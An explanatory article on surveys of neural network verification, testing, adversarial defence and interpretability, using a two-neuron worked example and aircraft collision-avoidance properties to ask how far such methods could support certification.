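# Surveys of neural network verification, testing, adversarial defence and interpretability, and how far their methods can certify a network

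## What a neural network is, and what it means to certify one

A neural network is a mathematical function whose constants are not written by a programmer but adjusted by a computer as it works through training examples. Engineers use networks to recognise objects in photographs, process language and advise pilots, and in a car or an aircraft a wrong output can kill. Between 2018 and 2021, several review articles collected the methods proposed for showing that a network is safe to use. The best known, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* by Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), covers 202 papers under four headings: verification, testing, adversarial attack and defence, and interpretability. Whether these methods could support a certificate like an airliner's depends on what kind of object a network is and what a certificate means.

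### The network as a function

A trained network takes a list of numbers and returns a list of scores. For a photograph the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Between input and output sit layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number from the layer before by a constant called a weight, adds up the products, adds one more constant called a bias, and passes the total through a simple fixed function. The most popular choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. In symbols, layer i computes

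z_i = ReLU(W_i · z_(i−1) + b_i),

where W_i is the table of weights and b_i the list of biases. The last layer usually leaves out the ReLU. Its outputs are the scores, one for each possible label, and the network's answer is the label with the highest score.

A trained network is deterministic, and anyone who has its weights can recompute every number in it. Certifying it is difficult because of the ReLUs. Without them, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and school algebra would give its largest and smallest values over any range of inputs. Each ReLU acts as a switch that is on for some inputs and off for others, so n ReLUs have up to 2^n combinations of settings. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reluplex* that a solver that treats each combination separately must solve 2^n problems in the worst case. The aircraft networks they studied have 300 ReLUs each, and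 2^300 has 91 digits.

A network with two hidden neurons is small enough to work out by hand. In this two-neuron example the inputs x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, and

- z1 = 2·x1 − x2
- z2 = x1 − 2·x2
- score A = ReLU(z1)
- score B = ReLU(z2) + 0.5

For the input p = (0.6, 0.35), z1 = 1.2 − 0.35 = 0.85 and z2 = 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. The first neuron is active, meaning its value before ReLU is not negative, so it outputs 0.85. The second is inactive and outputs zero. Score A is 0.85 and score B is 0.5, so the label is A. The margin, which is the chosen label's score minus the highest other score, is 0.35.

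Near p, the second neuron stays off and the lead of A over B is 2·x1 − x2 − 0.5. Where x1 is more than twice x2, that neuron switches on and the lead becomes x1 + x2 − 0.5. Where x2 is more than twice x1, both neurons are off and the label is always B. Each region has its own simple formula. A large network works the same way but has far too many regions to list.

### What a certificate asserts

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviews 217 papers with the car and aircraft industries in mind. It takes its definition from a 1999 article on software safety by P. Rodriguez-Dapena, which describes certification as a procedure by which a third party gives "written assurance that a product ...". Under this definition, someone must state the requirements beforehand, and someone other than the maker must sign that they are met.

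In practice, the maker brings evidence to an authority such as the European aviation safety agency before the product goes into use. Industry standards define what evidence is enough. DO-178C covers airborne software, and ISO 26262 covers the electronics of road vehicles. Both grade a component by how serious its failure would be, and the grade determines the criteria it must meet. For the most critical airborne software, the guidance calls for tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

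That demand makes sense because a programmer wrote the decision. An inspector can start from a requirement, find the lines of code that implement it, and check them. Tambon and colleagues write that people build ordinary software deductively, by writing down rules, whereas a learning system arrives at its rules inductively, from data. A network has no line of code for a given requirement. Even in the two-neuron example, no single constant makes p an A, because most of the constants contribute at once.

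It can also be impossible to write down the requirement. For a collision-avoidance network, an engineer can specify that it must always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. For a camera that must spot pedestrians, nobody can list the arrays of pixel values that show a pedestrian, which is why engineers train a network to do it. Tambon and colleagues conclude that the specification must now cover the data and the learning process as well as the code, which makes most of the older standards inapplicable. ISO/PAS 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, comes closest because it deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, but they found that it sets no strict criteria for the problems typical of learned systems. In 2021 they knew of no method for third-party certification of machine learning.

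Machine-learning papers call a defence "certified" when they have a mathematical proof about a network's behaviour near particular inputs, even though no authority has approved the network. Huang and colleagues also class verification and testing as "certification techniques". It is safer to treat both as sources of evidence that a certifying body might or might not accept.

### Small changes to an input

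Much of that evidence concerns the requirement that a small change to the input should not change the label. Networks fail this requirement on adversarial examples. Huang and colleagues define an adversarial example as an altered input that is close to an original on which the network and a person agree, and that the person still labels the same way but the network does not. They note that adversarial examples can occur without an attacker. Their survey reproduces a case in which changing one pixel in an image of a green traffic light led a state-of-the-art network to classify it as red.

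"Close" needs a measure, and researchers mostly use these:

- The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single input number.
- The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The L0 distance is how many of the input numbers changed at all.

Moving from p = (0.6, 0.35) to (0.45, 0.45) changes the coordinates by −0.15 and +0.10, so the L-infinity distance is 0.15, the L2 distance is about 0.18 and the L0 distance is 2. At the new point, z1 is 0.45 and z2 is −0.45, so A's score is 0.45, B's is 0.5, and the label flips.

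The choice of measure matters more for images. Turning one pixel of a 784-pixel image from black to white gives an L0 distance of only 1 but the largest possible L-infinity distance. Brightening every pixel by 0.01 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.01 but an L0 distance of 784. A person would probably see a speck in the first image and no change in the second. Neither distance measures what people see, and Huang and colleagues list finding one closer to human perception as an open problem. Until someone finds one, closeness is a substitute for the judgement that a person would give both inputs the same label. In the two-neuron example, the inputs depict nothing, so people have no view on the right label at (0.45, 0.45), and we can only stipulate whether the flip there is an error.

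### Four kinds of evidence

A property is a precise statement about a network's inputs and outputs. Verifying it means either proving that it holds for every input in a region or finding an input that breaks it. A typical property for the two-neuron example is "every input within L-infinity distance 0.05 of p gets label A" (a case of local robustness). Sampling cannot prove this because the region holds infinitely many points, but arithmetic can. Over the whole square, z1 is at least 0.70 and z2 is at most 0.05, so A scores at least 0.70 and B at most 0.55, which proves the property.

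A verifier, a computer program that does this for larger networks, can be unsound or incomplete. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, allow a verifier three answers: holds, violated or unknown. A sound verifier never answers "holds" when the property is false. A complete one, given enough time, never answers "unknown", and never answers "violated" when the property is true. A verifier should be judged on both criteria, because a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound and one that always answered "holds" would be complete. Soundness matters more for safety, because an incomplete verifier wastes effort while an unsound one can produce a false proof. Many verifiers give up completeness for speed by computing a set somewhat larger than the set of outputs the network can produce. If everything in the larger set is acceptable, the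 property holds. If part of it is not, the fault may lie in the network or in the overestimate.

Testing takes less computation than verification, so it is feasible for networks far too large to verify. The tester runs the network on a finite collection of inputs and checks each output, which guarantees nothing about inputs outside the collection. To judge whether a collection is thorough, researchers borrowed the idea of coverage from software engineering. Coverage is the share of a list of internal conditions, such as "this neuron is active", that the tests have triggered. The single input p triggers one of two such conditions. Huang and colleagues say that high coverage intuitively suggests a lower chance of undetected bugs, but an auditor should note that this is only an intuition.

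An attack is a search for adversarial examples, and a defence is anything that makes the search harder, such as training on the examples that earlier attacks found. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust at that input, but a failed attack may only mean that the attacker used a weak method. Huang and colleagues therefore say that attacks and defences cannot certify a network directly, and they include them for the insight they offer. Certified defences are an exception because each has a proved bound on how far an input can move before the label changes.

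Explanation, unlike certification, aims to show why the network gave a particular output. Some methods rank the inputs by influence. At p, score A equals 2·x1 − x2, so x1 has twice the influence of x2, in the opposite direction. Other methods replace the whole network with a simpler model that a person can follow. Huang and colleagues sum up their view as "Trustworthiness = Certification + Explanation". They compare this to established industries, where an authority certifies a product before it goes on sale and investigators report on the cause if it later does something unexpected. Explaining one decision helps with such a report, but does not by itself show that the next decision will be right.

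### Why the surveys appeared when they did

Most of this research concerns a problem that dates from December 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network and every image they tried, they could compute a barely visible change that made the network misclassify the image. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different data. In experiments with handwritten digits, random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits still left 51% of them correctly classified, while computed changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. Testing with random noise alone would therefore have missed the weakness. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave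 a simple and fast way to generate such inputs and trained networks on them.

Proof methods lagged behind. A 2010 verifier by Pulina and Tacchella handled networks of fewer than ten neurons. In 2016 Huang, who later led the survey, published *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* with Kwiatkowska and colleagues. It gave a framework for searching the neighbourhood of an image exhaustively, with self-driving cars as one motive. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved properties of 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Earlier dedicated tools had managed only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Ehlers released a second solver that year with *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, and described it as still fragile and prone to running out of time on hard properties. These were the first verifiers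 to handle a network intended for an aircraft, but they were far too limited for the image-recognition networks of the day, which had millions of hidden neurons.

In March 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was crossing the road in Tempe, Arizona, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Days later, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot crashed in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. Huang and colleagues cite a press report on each crash in their opening paragraph, using Electrek's *NTSB releases preliminary report on fatal Tesla crash on Autopilot* (2018) for the Tesla, and their abstract mentions fatal incidents involving self-driving cars. "Self-driving" is a loose description of the Tesla,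 because Autopilot was a driver-assistance system. The NTSB attributed that crash to the system's limitations and the driver's distraction.

The survey appeared that December. Most of its 202 papers date from after 2017, and Tambon and colleagues likewise found that certification terms became common in machine-learning papers only after that year. Many of the methods the surveys describe were therefore a year or two old when they were reviewed, and researchers had not yet made a determined attempt to break most of them.

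## Choosing a survey: what each one covers

Anyone who uses a survey to judge safety evidence depends on when its literature search ended, how its papers were chosen, and what it left out. Seven surveys from 2018 to 2021 cover enough of the field to be useful. They overlap less than their titles suggest, and two cover older material than their publication dates imply.

### The best-known survey

Huang and colleagues posted their survey online in December 2018 as *Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks: A Survey* and revised it until May 2020. *Computer Science Review* published it that year under its current, longer title. The eight authors came from four British universities and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the UK Ministry of Defence. Dstl funded part of the work through a project on coverage metrics for testing AI, a subject that takes up much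 of one chapter. Huang and at least one co-author, Wenjie Ruan, had also built verification methods of the kind the survey reviews.

The introduction says only that covering all the related research is difficult. It lists no databases, search terms or rules for including a paper, so a reader cannot tell whether the authors rejected a missing paper or never saw it.

Even in the May 2020 version, the survey's chart of surveyed papers by year runs only from 2008 to 2018. If the chart is complete, the papers from after 2017, which make up most of the survey, all date from 2018. The revisions may have added some later work, but it is safest to read the survey as describing the field at the end of 2018.

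Its main strength is balanced coverage. Verification and testing together fill pages 22 to 44, attack and defence pages 45 to 58, and interpretability pages 59 to 70. The verification chapter sorts methods by the strength of their guarantee: a definite yes or no, a bound on the answer, a pair of bounds that converge on the answer, or a statistical estimate. This ordering is useful even to readers who don't know the tools, because the first thing to ask about any claimed proof is which kind of guarantee it gives.

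### Surveys with a written search protocol

Tambon and colleagues conducted a systematic literature review, in which researchers publish their search and selection procedure with the results. They searched seven academic databases for work from January 2015 to September 2020 and got 13,464 results. Pruning and removing duplicates left 1,463. Two of the authors judged these independently, mostly from titles and abstracts. They agreed to reject 1,000 and accept 163, then met to discuss the remaining 300 and kept 86. Full reading removed another 36 papers that were out of scope or scored too low on a list of quality questions. Four more papers came from reference lists, bringing the total to 217.

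The Tambon survey is far easier to check than the Huang survey, and its data are online, but its search procedure still has gaps. Google Scholar shows at most 1,000 results per search. Tambon and colleagues ran two searches for each of six years, so they could get at most 12,000 results, and they got 11,912. Most of those searches probably hit the limit, so an unknown number of papers never reached the reviewers. The search terms were also a compromise. "Certification" alone returned work on educational certificates, so they combined it with transport words such as "automotive", "pilot" and "avionic".

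They sort the papers into six groups, which they call pillars:

- Robustness, which includes adversarial examples.
- Uncertainty, meaning whether a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong.
- Explainability.
- Verification, which for them includes testing.
- Safe reinforcement learning, for systems that learn by trial and error from rewards.
- Direct certification, meaning proposals for a whole certification procedure.

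Only 14 of the 217 papers belong to the last group. Most of the others solve one technical problem in a general setting, without trying to meet a standard's full requirements for a particular vehicle or aircraft. The sample still leans towards industry, as companies wrote 40% of the papers, either alone or with universities. The review's backers included the aerospace companies Thales Canada, Bell Textron Canada, CAE and Bombardier.

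Zhang and Li (2020), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, did the same type of review for control software in systems whose failure could kill people or do serious damage. It covers papers from January 2011 to November 2018, so, like Huang's, it was published in 2020 but stops at 2018. They searched six digital libraries, found 950 papers after removing duplicates, and cut these to 27 in three rounds of reading. They then added 56 more from the references in those 27.

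Zhang and Li's review is less about control software than its title suggests. Of its 83 papers, 59 concern no particular application, 13 concern cars, and five each concern aircraft and robots. Interpretability is the largest topic, with 31 papers. Zhang and Li list lack of peer review as a ground for exclusion, but they included 25 preprints because they thought the field was too young to ignore early work. The most distinctive part of the review compares the literature with IEC 61508-3, the software part of an international standard on the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems. An engineer who already works to that standard can see which of its aims had attracted research by the time of the review.

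Tambon and colleagues criticise this review for stopping in 2018 and for omitting uncertainty. Most of the papers they found date from 2019 and 2020, which supports the first criticism.

*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), by a different Zhang, is a third survey with a protocol. The researchers ran 81 keyword searches before 15 May 2019 and kept 50 papers, then found 59 more through reference lists. They then wrote to the authors whose papers they had collected, asking for missing work and corrections to the survey's descriptions, and added another 35 papers.

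In both of the Zhang reviews, keyword search found only about a third of the final list. One likely reason is that researchers from software engineering, machine learning and control theory use different words for the same thing. Zhang and colleagues give this as their reason for going beyond keywords. Tambon and colleagues added only four papers from reference lists, but they limited these to papers that their sample cited repeatedly, so the small number is weak evidence that their search had found nearly everything. They also say that being exhaustive was not possible.

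A protocol also doesn't test whether a method works. Tambon and colleagues' quality questions include whether a paper states its aim, method and limitations, but not whether another team has reproduced the result. Zhang and Li describe defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks from attack, and report that stronger attacks had defeated it. A certifier who finds a method in a survey, even a careful one, still has to check later work on it.

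### Surveys of one method or one industry

Huang and colleagues' testing chapter mostly reviews ways of testing a trained network. The testing survey by Zhang and colleagues also covers ways of finding faults that can spoil a network in the training data, the training program and the underlying software libraries. It includes fairness, privacy and speed among the properties to test. Of the 144 papers it covers, about 120 concern systems that learn from labelled examples and only one concerns reinforcement learning. It leaves out formal proof and refers readers to the survey by Xiang's group.

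*Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, October 2018) covers cyber-physical systems, meaning machines such as cars and drones in which software reads sensors and moves physical parts. Much of it deals with neural networks as controllers, learning a model of a system from its behaviour, and safe reinforcement learning. Long stretches give each paper one paragraph and hardly compare the papers. Xiang and colleagues say they planned to extend the control section in later revisions.

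Its tables of tools conveniently list the size of the network next to the worst running time. For Reluplex, the 2017 verifier, that time is 394,517 seconds, or about four and a half days. The sizes are less reliable. The Reluplex row lists 2,400 neurons, but the aircraft networks of Katz and colleagues have 300 each. It seems someone multiplied 300 by the eight layers. In the same table, the row for another verifier lists 300 neurons for a network with the same five inputs and five outputs. It is safer to quote these figures from the original papers.

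*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) is the better guide for readers interested only in formal proof. Urban and Miné both work on verifying ordinary software, and they start from how aircraft makers already use such verification. One of their examples is Astrée, a tool that checks programs of a few million lines for run-time errors, such as arithmetic overflow, and raises very few false alarms. The standard for airborne software has accepted formal methods as certification evidence since it was revised in the 2010s. Drawing on this practice, Urban and Miné require any verifier of learned systems to be sound and to run without help from a human prover.

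They take soundness to include floating-point computation, the rounded arithmetic that computers use. This matters to a certifier because a proof about exact numbers may not hold for rounded ones. Besides neural networks, their review covers support vector machines, decision-tree ensembles, data preparation and the training process. They do not try to cover attacks or explanation methods.

*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to a car maker's view. Its 41 authors belong to 16 institutions, including Bosch, Continental, BMW, Volkswagen, Opel, Audi and ZF, and they write for both machine-learning experts and safety engineers. They survey "safety mechanisms", meaning any practicable methods that address one or more known weaknesses of a network. These include methods for choosing training data, detecting inputs unlike the training data, and measuring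 a network's confidence, topics that Huang and colleagues leave to a closing chapter on future challenges or do not treat at length. Verification and formal testing share a chapter of about three pages.

Houben and colleagues are also good at pointing out where a method has not yet been applied to the task that needs it. For instance, most research on detecting unfamiliar inputs used networks that give a whole image one label. They found only a few such studies on networks that locate many objects in one scene, as a car has to do.

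### The seven side by side

In this table, "none given" means that the survey's abstract and introduction give none.

| Survey | Last search | Papers | Selection method | Kinds of evidence | Declared exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | None given; chart ends in 2018, last revision May 2020 | 202 | None given | All four | None given |
| Tambon and colleagues | September 2020 | 217 | Seven databases, two independent reviewers, quality scores | All four, plus uncertainty and safe reinforcement learning | Hardware, security and privacy, accuracy-only papers, methods that cannot apply to transport, other reviews |
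| Zhang and Li | November 2018 | 83 | Six libraries (27 papers), reference lists (56) | All four, plus tolerance of hardware and software faults | Work without peer review (though they kept preprints), not in English, without full text, or not about multilayer networks |
| Zhang and colleagues | May 2019 | 144 | Keyword search (50), reference lists (59), suggestions from authors (35) | Testing | Formal verification, routine accuracy measurement, machine learning as a tool for testing other software |
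| Xiang and colleagues | None given; dated October 2018 | None given | None given | Verification, with some testing and defence | None given |
| Urban and Miné | None given; dated April 2021 | None given | None given | Verification | Everything except formal methods |
| Houben and colleagues | None given; dated April 2021 | None given | None given | All four, with verification and testing brief | None given |

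The surveys can't be ranked by how many papers they cover. Tambon and colleagues cover 217 and Huang and colleagues cover 202, but the two surveys answer different questions, and a large count partly reflects a broad definition of the subject.

### Matching the survey to the reader

A newcomer who wants all four kinds of evidence explained at similar length should start with Huang and colleagues. Tambon and colleagues are a better starting point for someone who has to assess a particular car or aircraft system, because they begin from certification and readers can trace how they selected each paper. Their survey is broad, so a reader who needs to know how a verifier works will soon want Urban and Miné as well. Zhang and colleagues suit a software tester, Houben and colleagues an engineer who builds camera systems, and Zhang and Li a safety engineer who already works to IEC 61508. The survey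 by Xiang and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, except to people who put neural networks inside control loops.

The surveys' definitions of robustness still apply, as does their distinction between a proof and a statistical estimate. The running times, limits on network size and lists of the best tools they report went out of date quickly. So did any claim that a defence had held up, because it could cover only the attacks known at the time.

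The passages on standards are also out of date. Tambon and colleagues list ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety and AI, as still under development, but ISO published it in January 2024. They discuss the specification on the safety of the intended functionality in its provisional form, but it became a full standard, ISO 21448, in 2022.

The largest change in what the surveys cover is the addition of language processing. In 2021, Tambon and colleagues found no papers specifically on it in their sample and suggested that its safety-critical uses were scarce, which was reasonable at the time. Two years later, Huang led a sequel on large language models.

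## Writing down the property to be certified

A proof about a network is only as useful as the property it proves, and someone has to write that property down. Urban and Miné describe where these properties come from when aircraft makers verify ordinary software. Some come from the programming language, because no program should divide by zero or read past the end of a list. Engineers write others as contracts, which state what each function may assume about its inputs and what must then be true of its output. Sometimes an existing program is the standard. The compiler CompCert, for example, comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the source code.

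Neural networks have rough counterparts to all of these. Local robustness resembles the ban on dividing by zero, since it makes sense for any network that assigns labels, whatever the labels are for. This probably explains much of its popularity. According to Huang and colleagues, every testing method that existed when they wrote concerned local robustness. Contracts and reference programs are rarer, because writing them requires knowing the network's task.

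### The four properties

Huang and colleagues define four properties over a region of inputs η, which is usually every input within some radius of a chosen one. In the two-neuron example, η is the region within L-infinity distance 0.1 of p = (0.6, 0.35), so x1 runs from 0.5 to 0.7 and x2 from 0.25 to 0.45. Below, f_l(x) is the network's score for label l at input x.

Local robustness holds when one label has the highest score throughout the region:

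∃l ∀x∈η ∀j: f_l(x) ≥ f_j(x)

In words, there is (∃) a label l such that, for every (∀) input x in the region and every label j, l scores at least as high as j. A tie counts as robust. A targeted form rules out just one label j, and holds when every input in the region has some label that scores higher than j. It suits cases where one mistake is much worse than the others. For example, a car that mistakes a red light for amber may still slow down, but one that mistakes it for green won't.

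Output reachability concerns the set of all outputs that the region can produce:

Reach(f, η) = {f(x) : x ∈ η}

The two-neuron network outputs a pair of scores, (A, B). For the region around p, the exact reachable set is a line segment, where B is 0.5 and A runs from 0.55 to 1.05, and a triangle resting on it with corners (0.75, 0.5), (1.05, 0.5) and (1.15, 0.7). The verification problem in the survey is to decide whether Reach(f, η) equals a given set Y. An engineer usually needs only that the outputs stay inside an acceptable set, not that they fill it.

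The interval property is closer to that need. It concerns a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, and the set must contain every reachable output:

Interval(f, η) ⊇ {f(x) : x ∈ η}

Many sets qualify, and smaller ones are more informative to an engineer. The smallest is the convex hull, which in the example is the triangle with corners (0.55, 0.5), (1.05, 0.5) and (1.15, 0.7). A box is cruder, with A from 0.55 to 1.15 and B from 0.5 to 0.7. Finding some such set is trivial, because the set of all possible score lists qualifies. Huang and colleagues attribute this to all outputs lying between 0 and 1. That range holds for the inputs, which they scale to it, but not for the scores, since A reaches 1.15 here.

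The Lipschitzian property takes its name from the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. It measures how steeply the output can change, as the largest ratio between the change in output and the distance moved, over all pairs of inputs u and v in the region:

Lips(f, η, L_p) = sup |f(u) − f(v)| / ‖u − v‖_p

Here "sup" means the largest value that the ratio reaches or approaches, and L_p is the chosen distance measure. Near p, score A in the example is 2·x1 − x2, so it falls fastest when x1 decreases and x2 increases by the same amount r. This lowers A by 3r, so its Lipschitz constant under the L-infinity distance is 3. Score B has the same constant, because z2 is x1 − 2·x2.

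### Getting one property from another

Once the exact reachable set is known, local robustness and the interval property take little extra work to check. In the example, score A leads score B at every point of the set. The smallest lead is 0.05, where A is 0.55 and B is 0.5, so the region is locally robust. The convex hull gives the same answer because the lead is a difference of two scores, so its smallest value over a triangle is at a corner, and that corner belongs to the reachable set.

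The box is inconclusive because it includes the pair A = 0.55 and B = 0.7, for which the label would be B. The network never produces this pair, since A is lowest at the input (0.5, 0.45), where the second neuron is inactive, and B is highest at (0.7, 0.25), where A is also highest. The box includes the pair because it records the range of each score but not how the scores vary together. Smaller regions have smaller boxes, and this method proves label A up to a radius of 0.075.

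A Lipschitz constant also yields local robustness if the margin is known. Where only the first neuron is active, the margin is 2·x1 − x2 − 0.5, which changes by at most 3 per unit of radius. Where both neurons are active, it is x1 + x2 − 0.5, which changes by at most 2. The margin at p is 0.35, so within radius 0.1 it is at least 0.35 − 0.3 = 0.05. The label is safe up to a radius of 0.35 / 3, or about 0.117. This limit is exact, because the two scores tie at 0.5 at roughly (0.483, 0.467).

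Someone who knew only that each score separately changes by at most 3 would have to allow for A falling while B rises, at a combined rate of 6 per unit. The same network at the same input then has these proved radii:

| Information used | Largest radius proved |
|---|---|
| Each score changes by at most 3 per unit of radius | 0.058 |
| A separate range for each score (the box) | 0.075 |
| The convex hull of the reachable scores | 0.117 |
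| The margin changes by at most 3 per unit of radius | 0.117 |

All four figures are correct, but a certifier who saw only 0.058 would think the network about half as robust as it is. The figures also depend on the distance measure. Under the L2 distance, the margin changes by at most √5, or about 2.24, per unit, and the safe radius is about 0.157. Claimed radii can therefore be compared only if each is given with its distance measure and method.

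The Lipschitz constant and the reachable set are harder to connect, and Huang and colleagues draw the link as a dashed arrow in their diagram of the four properties. The reachable set does not show which input produced which output, so the set alone is not enough to calculate how much the output changes per unit of change in the input. A Lipschitz constant limits how far the outputs can spread but does not give the shape of the reachable set.

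### A quantifier in the wrong place

The formula for local robustness given above comes from a draft of the survey in which it is Definition 10. The revision of May 2020 numbers it Definition 8 and has its first two parts the other way round:

∀x∈η ∃l ∀j: f_l(x) ≥ f_j(x)

In words, every input in the region has some label whose score is at least as high as every other label's. Every network satisfies this at every radius, because any finite list of scores has a highest one.

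The two-neuron example at radius 0.2 shows the difference. The region now includes (0.4, 0.55), where z1 is 0.8 − 0.55 = 0.25 and z2 is −0.7, so A scores 0.25, B scores 0.5 and the label is B. The formula in the May 2020 revision still holds because it lets l differ between inputs, so l can be A for p and B for (0.4, 0.55). The correct version requires one l for the whole region. A fails at (0.4, 0.55) and B fails at p, so the network is not robust at this radius.

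This is a slip in the notation, and the intended meaning is clear. The sentence beside the formula describes one label for all inputs in the region, and the later passage on how the properties relate also has the quantifiers in the right order. The targeted formula correctly begins "for every input there is a label", because a different label may beat j at each input, and the two formulas may have been mixed up in revision. The draft isn't a safe replacement either, because it frames the Lipschitzian verification problem as deciding whether the constant is at least some value d, whereas a safety argument needs it to be at most d.

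The survey's idea is sound, but the May 2020 formula would not work as a requirement because every network satisfies it. Katz and colleagues avoid this mistake by calling a network robust at x for a given radius if every input within that radius gets the same label as x.

Neither wording mentions the correct label, so a network that answered B to everything would be locally robust at every input and every radius. Local robustness is useful as evidence only if there is some other reason to believe the label at the centre of the region, which in practice is that a person supplied it. Someone also has to choose the radius. Katz and colleagues found that the largest safe radius varied between inputs, and they expected that engineers would have to set acceptable thresholds individually.

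### Requirements from engineering

The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues studied allow properties of the contract type. Each network receives the distance to another aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five advisories ("clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right) and selects the one with the lowest score. The designers made 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

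Katz and colleagues call their first property φ1. In full, it is:

- Networks: all 45.
- Inputs: the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second, and the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second. The angles can take any value.
- Output: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500.

In metric units, the intruder is about 17 kilometres away and moving at no more than 18 metres per second. An engineer chose this region because the intruder poses no threat anywhere in it, and the property does not depend on a recorded encounter or a radius around one. A pilot could read the property and disagree with it.

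φ1 is weaker than the requirement behind it, which is presumably that the system should not alert a pilot to a distant, slow aircraft. It limits the score for "clear of conflict" to at most 1,500 but does not require that score to be the lowest. φ6 does require the "clear of conflict" advisory when the intruder is far enough away, but Katz and colleagues tested it on only one network.

The survey's forms can express most of these requirements if the input region does not have to surround a data point. φ1 is an interval property, because the outputs with a "clear of conflict" score at or below 1,500 form a convex set. φ3 applies when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, and it requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. This is targeted robustness with the order of the scores reversed. The outputs φ3 allows do not form a convex set, so it does not fit the survey's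 definition of interval verification.

A formal requirement can itself be wrong. φ2 covers the same encounters as φ1 and forbids "clear of conflict" from being the worst-scoring advisory. Of the 36 networks it applies to, 35 violated it. Katz and colleagues report that this was later found acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. When φ8 failed, they attributed the failure to the network and planned to retrain it. It helped that they could compare the network with the lookup table of advisories it replaces, much as CompCert's proof compares machine code with source code. An auditor should ask which properties failed as well as which were proved, and why the developers dropped any requirement instead of fixing the network.

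Proving these ten properties would also not show that two aircraft avoid colliding when their pilots follow the advisories, because each property concerns the advisories at a single moment. Katz and colleagues left that question to future work, and suggested combining their method with an existing analysis of how aircraft move under a related controller.

### Human judgement and its substitute

Nobody can specify the correct behaviour of a pedestrian-detection camera with a numerical limit like "at most 60 feet per second". Huang and colleagues instead define errors through a "human decision oracle", a function H that returns a person's scores for every label on any input. The network errs at an input when its top label differs from the top label of H.

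This definition captures what people mean by a mistake, but nobody can compute H, and a person can't label the infinitely many images in a region. H also returns one answer per input, although two radiologists may disagree about a scan. The definition applies to "legitimate" inputs, but Huang and colleagues don't specify which arrays of pixel values are legitimate. Most possible arrays look like static and have no right label.

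In practice, a distance replaces the human oracle H. In their traffic light example, Huang and colleagues treat any two images a very small distance apart as the same. This approximation can fail in both directions, and one of their examples shows it missing an error. Adding rain to a road scene made a driving network turn left instead of right. Rain changes many pixels, so the wet scene lies far outside any small radius around the dry one, even though the road is the same to a driver. A network could therefore be locally robust at every dry photograph in a test set and still make this error.

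The opposite failure is easier to see with the two-neuron network. Suppose its inputs meant something, and people would call an input A only when x1 exceeds x2 by more than 0.1. They would agree with the network at p. At (0.5, 0.45), which is within radius 0.1 of p, they would answer B, but the network answers A. The proof of local robustness at radius 0.1 would still be correct, and it would guarantee that the network is wrong at this point. The same thing could happen with a real network wherever the true boundary between two labels passes close to an example, and the person certifying it usually cannot know where that boundary is.

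Huang and colleagues raise doubts about both parts of the problem in their closing chapter. On distance, they mention measures designed for images, such as the structural similarity index, which compares patterns instead of single pixels. They think this index is hard to use because it takes a lot of computation and has no simple formula for its gradient, the direction in which it changes fastest. Many of the methods they review need that gradient.

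Their other doubt, under the heading "Verification Completeness", is whether the list of properties covers everything that makes a network correct. A verifier that is complete in the usual sense can still be checking an incomplete list. They accept that correctness may include properties beyond their four. They also point out that researchers had built separate methods for each property, and they ask for one high-level language that could express them all, like the temporal logics engineers use to describe how concurrent systems behave over time. They think such a language is hard to develop because systems that learn from data come without specifications. They suggest deriving specifications from the training data, for instance from how the examples are scattered across the input space. But a specification drawn from the same data as the network will tend to have the same gaps, such as omitting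 wheelchair users if the data contain none.

The survey also suggests starting from the whole machine. A car, for example, also contains ordinary planning and control software, and its engineers could use that software to work out what they need from the network. Huang and colleagues cite a 2017 framework by Dreossi and colleagues that searches for violations of requirements on a complete system with a learned component inside. A requirement such as "the car stops before it reaches a person" needs no definition of a person in pixels, provided that the person's position is available from a source other than the camera. The approach works in a simulator, which supplies that position, but the result then depends on how closely the simulated images resemble real ones.

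Later slides from the ACPS Group, the first author's research group, add security, accountability, fairness, privacy and transparency to the properties to consider in certification. Several of these are harder to express as a formula than robustness, and the slides list the complex relations between properties as a challenge.

### A common language for properties

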